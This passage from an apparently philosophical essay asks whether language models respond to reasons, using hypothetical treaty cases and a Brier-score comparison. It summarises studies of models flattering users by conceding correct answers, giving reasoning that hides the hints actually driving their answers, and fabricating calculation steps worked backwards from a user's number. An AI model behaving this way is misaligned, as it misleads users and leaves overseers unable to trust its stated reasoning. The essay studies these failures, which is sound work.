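A better test is whether any process inside the model works the same way regardless of subject. Nicholas Shea distinguishes transitions that depend on particular contents, such as going from "Curiosity killed the" to "cat", from those that apply one procedure to any content, as a logical rule does. Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to follow simple programs in which one variable takes its value from another, which takes its value from a third. By changing the network's internal activity, they found that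 it had learned a procedure for following the chain that did not depend on the particular variables and values. Early in training it relied on shallow tricks, and it learned the procedure later. The evidence is less clear for models trained on ordinary text. Kim and colleagues (2025) found a general mechanism for syllogisms in such models, but stored knowledge about the world could override it.

That resembles a person who knows how to follow an argument but stops when she dislikes the conclusion. It also suggests how to test the charge about Vesk. If a model lowers its estimate only for treaties between countries, and not when a village council fails to approve the sale of a well, it has probably learned a pattern about treaties. If it lowers its estimate in both cases, and raises it again on learning that the agreement did not need approval, the simplest explanation is that it represents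 how approval bears on ownership.

Some philosophers would still not call this reasoning. Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker makes an inference only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion. Millière and Buckner note that many philosophers find such accounts too intellectual because the accounts exclude animals and unconscious thought. We can distinguish model A from model B without settling this dispute.

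### Taking responsibility for a claim

A stricter tradition regards giving reasons as a social practice. Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1956 that to call something knowledge is to place it in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Robert Brandom developed the idea with the example of a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is reliable, but it makes no claim, because it doesn't treat "That's red" as implying "That's coloured" or as ruling out "That's green". A speaker who makes the claim commits herself to its consequences. If she also says something incompatible with it, she loses her entitlement to both claims until she withdraws one.

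By this standard, contradictions matter a great deal, because giving reasons partly consists in repairing them. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) applied the standard to a short answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad treated the answer as a set of commitments and tested it by pushing the model to use morally loaded terms and by asking it to accept an invented research finding that clashed with one of its optimistic premises. Claude stayed coherent and could talk about revising its position, but it did not clearly retract what it had said. Muhammad concludes that people can use current models' explanations as tools in giving reasons, but that the models are not yet unambiguously participants in that practice.

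This is one answer from one model, and deciding whether a speaker has "cleanly" withdrawn a claim takes judgment. Many politicians would also fail to meet this standard. Still, it exposes a real limitation, since a model's withdrawal of a claim lasts only as long as the conversation. Someone else may also be held responsible for what a model says. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers.

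*Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a forum post, argues that until recently anything that could give reasons could also be held to account for them, so nobody needed to ask whether something could have one ability without the other. A commenter replied that language models cannot make amends, suffer penalties or persist over time as one coherent thing. A model might have all these limitations and still respond well to evidence. A person with severe amnesia, for example, could judge a treaty correctly but be unable to stand by her judgment the next day.

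Keshet's requirements are about moral responsibility too. He thinks responsibility requires commitments that the agent owns, and that picking tokens at random is not choosing. He is right that randomness adds nothing to agency, but it doesn't remove responsiveness to reasons. If a model outputs "Sudmark" 80% of the time before it is given text about the ratification and 30% of the time afterwards, the evidence has changed the probability of that answer, even though each answer is still sampled at random.

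### Shortcuts and eagerness to agree

People often decide by rules of thumb instead of weighing everything they know. In *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, Mölder (2025) interviewed the philosopher Emma Borg, who defends the common-sense view that adults typically act for the reasons they have. She argues that following a rule of thumb is not rational if the rule is a habit followed without appeal to reasons, but can be perfectly rational if the rule is a way of deciding on limited evidence, because good-enough judgments don't require all the evidence.

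A model might treat text written like a newspaper as more reliable than text written like a novel. Style is weak evidence of reliability, and a model that used it when it had nothing better would be doing what sensible people do. But if the model still relied on the style after being given evidence that the newspaper had invented the story, that would be mere habit rather than a response to reasons.

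Borg is more sceptical about language models than about people. She thinks their outputs are meaningful because they are well-formed sentences in a language people understand, but she would not treat the models as conversational partners. A partner is supposed to aim mostly at the truth, and she thinks models aim to convince and to produce what is likely. That describes pretraining well, but it is incomplete for models that developers have also trained to be accurate. It is harder to answer her other complaint, that a model will often reply "you're absolutely right" when a user tells it that it is wrong.

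In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked models questions, then told them that they didn't think the answer was right and asked whether they were sure. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. The researchers had given no argument, so the model had almost no reasons to respond to.

Giving way to an objection isn't always a fault. In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged the answers of three later models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to questions about mathematics and medicine. The models gave way in about 58% of cases, moving to a correct answer in about 44% of all cases and to an incorrect one in about 15%. The total is weak evidence about whether they respond to reasons. If most objections are right, a model that gives way to every objection will often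 improve its answers, just as Barry's beliefs would often be true if his hopes usually came true. To find out whether a model responds to reasons, one would have to compare how often it gives way to good and to bad arguments for the same answer.

Other irrelevant changes also affect models' answers. Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka (2023) found that the accuracy of several models on multiple-choice tests differed by 13 to 75 percentage points between the most and the least favourable order of the options. The order of options is a purer test than a user's opinion because it is plainly not evidence. Schuster and colleagues' result about repeated claims shows that newer models are still open to influences of this kind.

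### Whether the stated reasons did the work

A model's written reasoning may not show its actual reasons, even when it seems to. Clara's explanation was fluent and relevant, but it was not why she believed what she did.

Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice problems and had them reason before answering. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). In another, a user suggested an answer. Across 13 kinds of task, influences like these lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36%. Of the 426 explanations they reviewed that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the influence.

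One problem asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the bias, the model explained that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer and called the sentence plausible. When the examples favoured the other option, it explained that "eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in American football and called the sentence implausible. Each explanation looks like a reason, but the order of the options in the examples determined which one the model wrote.

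These were early models without special training in reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models with such training. They gave each model the same question with and without a hint and selected the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Nobody could perform this experiment on Lehrer's lawyer. In these cases, the model's reasoning without the hint had led to a different answer.

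Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku in a similar case. They asked it to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round the result, and added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate such a cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4. The researchers found that it had worked backwards from the user's 4 to get the 0.8, although it wrote the steps as if it had calculated the cosine first.

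Contradictory answers can show the same thing without any hint in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and supported each answer with an argument that looked reasonable by itself. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. Since the facts about X and Y were the same both times, the model in such cases must have favored one answer before it produced the argument.

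The studies disagree less than they seem to. Without hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was fairly consistent and almost never argued for both sides of a comparison. When a hint changed its answer, it usually didn't mention the hint, so its account of what influenced it was incomplete. None of these models is current, and they differed so much that we shouldn't assume newer ones have the same rates.

A model's written reasoning sometimes influences its answer. In the coin experiment, estimates followed the written count even when it was wrong. But Millière and Buckner report experiments in which the validity of a model's reasoning had surprisingly little to do with whether its answer was correct, and in which training on nonsensical reasoning even improved performance. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether a stated reason influences the answer, by changing the reason and seeing whether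 the answer changes.

Browning and Theunissen favour a pluralist approach to models that seem irrational, and the results fit it well. We don't need one kind of explanation for everything a model writes. If an answer about Vesk changes with the ratification, the ratification explains the change, but if it changes with the user's birthplace, we should look instead at what raters rewarded.

### Coherent but unresponsive, responsive but incoherent

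A model can have either coherence or responsiveness to reasons without the other. Model B can have a credence of 0.8 that Vesk belongs to Sudmark and 0.2 that it does not, keep both numbers whatever it reads, and never violate probabilism. Another model, D, could have credences of 0.8 and 0.3 in the same two claims before it learns that Orland never ratified the treaty, and 0.3 and 0.8 afterwards. D's credences sum to 1.1 each time, so it is always slightly incoherent, but it revises them when it should.

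We can compare the two with the Brier penalty. Suppose that, once the missing ratification is known, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3 that Vesk belongs to Sudmark. The penalties each model should then expect are:

| Model | Credence that Vesk is Sudmark's | Credence that it is not | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, coherent and unresponsive | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| D, responsive and incoherent | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
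| Coherent and responsive | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.42 |

The penalty for D's incoherence is 0.01, while the penalty for B's insensitivity to the evidence is 0.50. If the incoherence were larger or the evidence weaker, the penalty for incoherence could be the larger one. On the view that coherence is only a by-product of responding to reasons, D's extra 0.1 is itself a small failure to respond to them, because the evidence that supports 0.3 for one claim supports 0.7 for its denial.

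Similarly, a model trained on contradictory text may give conflicting answers in two languages about which country Crimea belongs to, and still interpret a treaty correctly in either one. Its developers could remove the contradiction by training it to answer "Ukraine" every time. But if the model then gave that answer regardless of what documents a user showed it, it would be more like model B than before.
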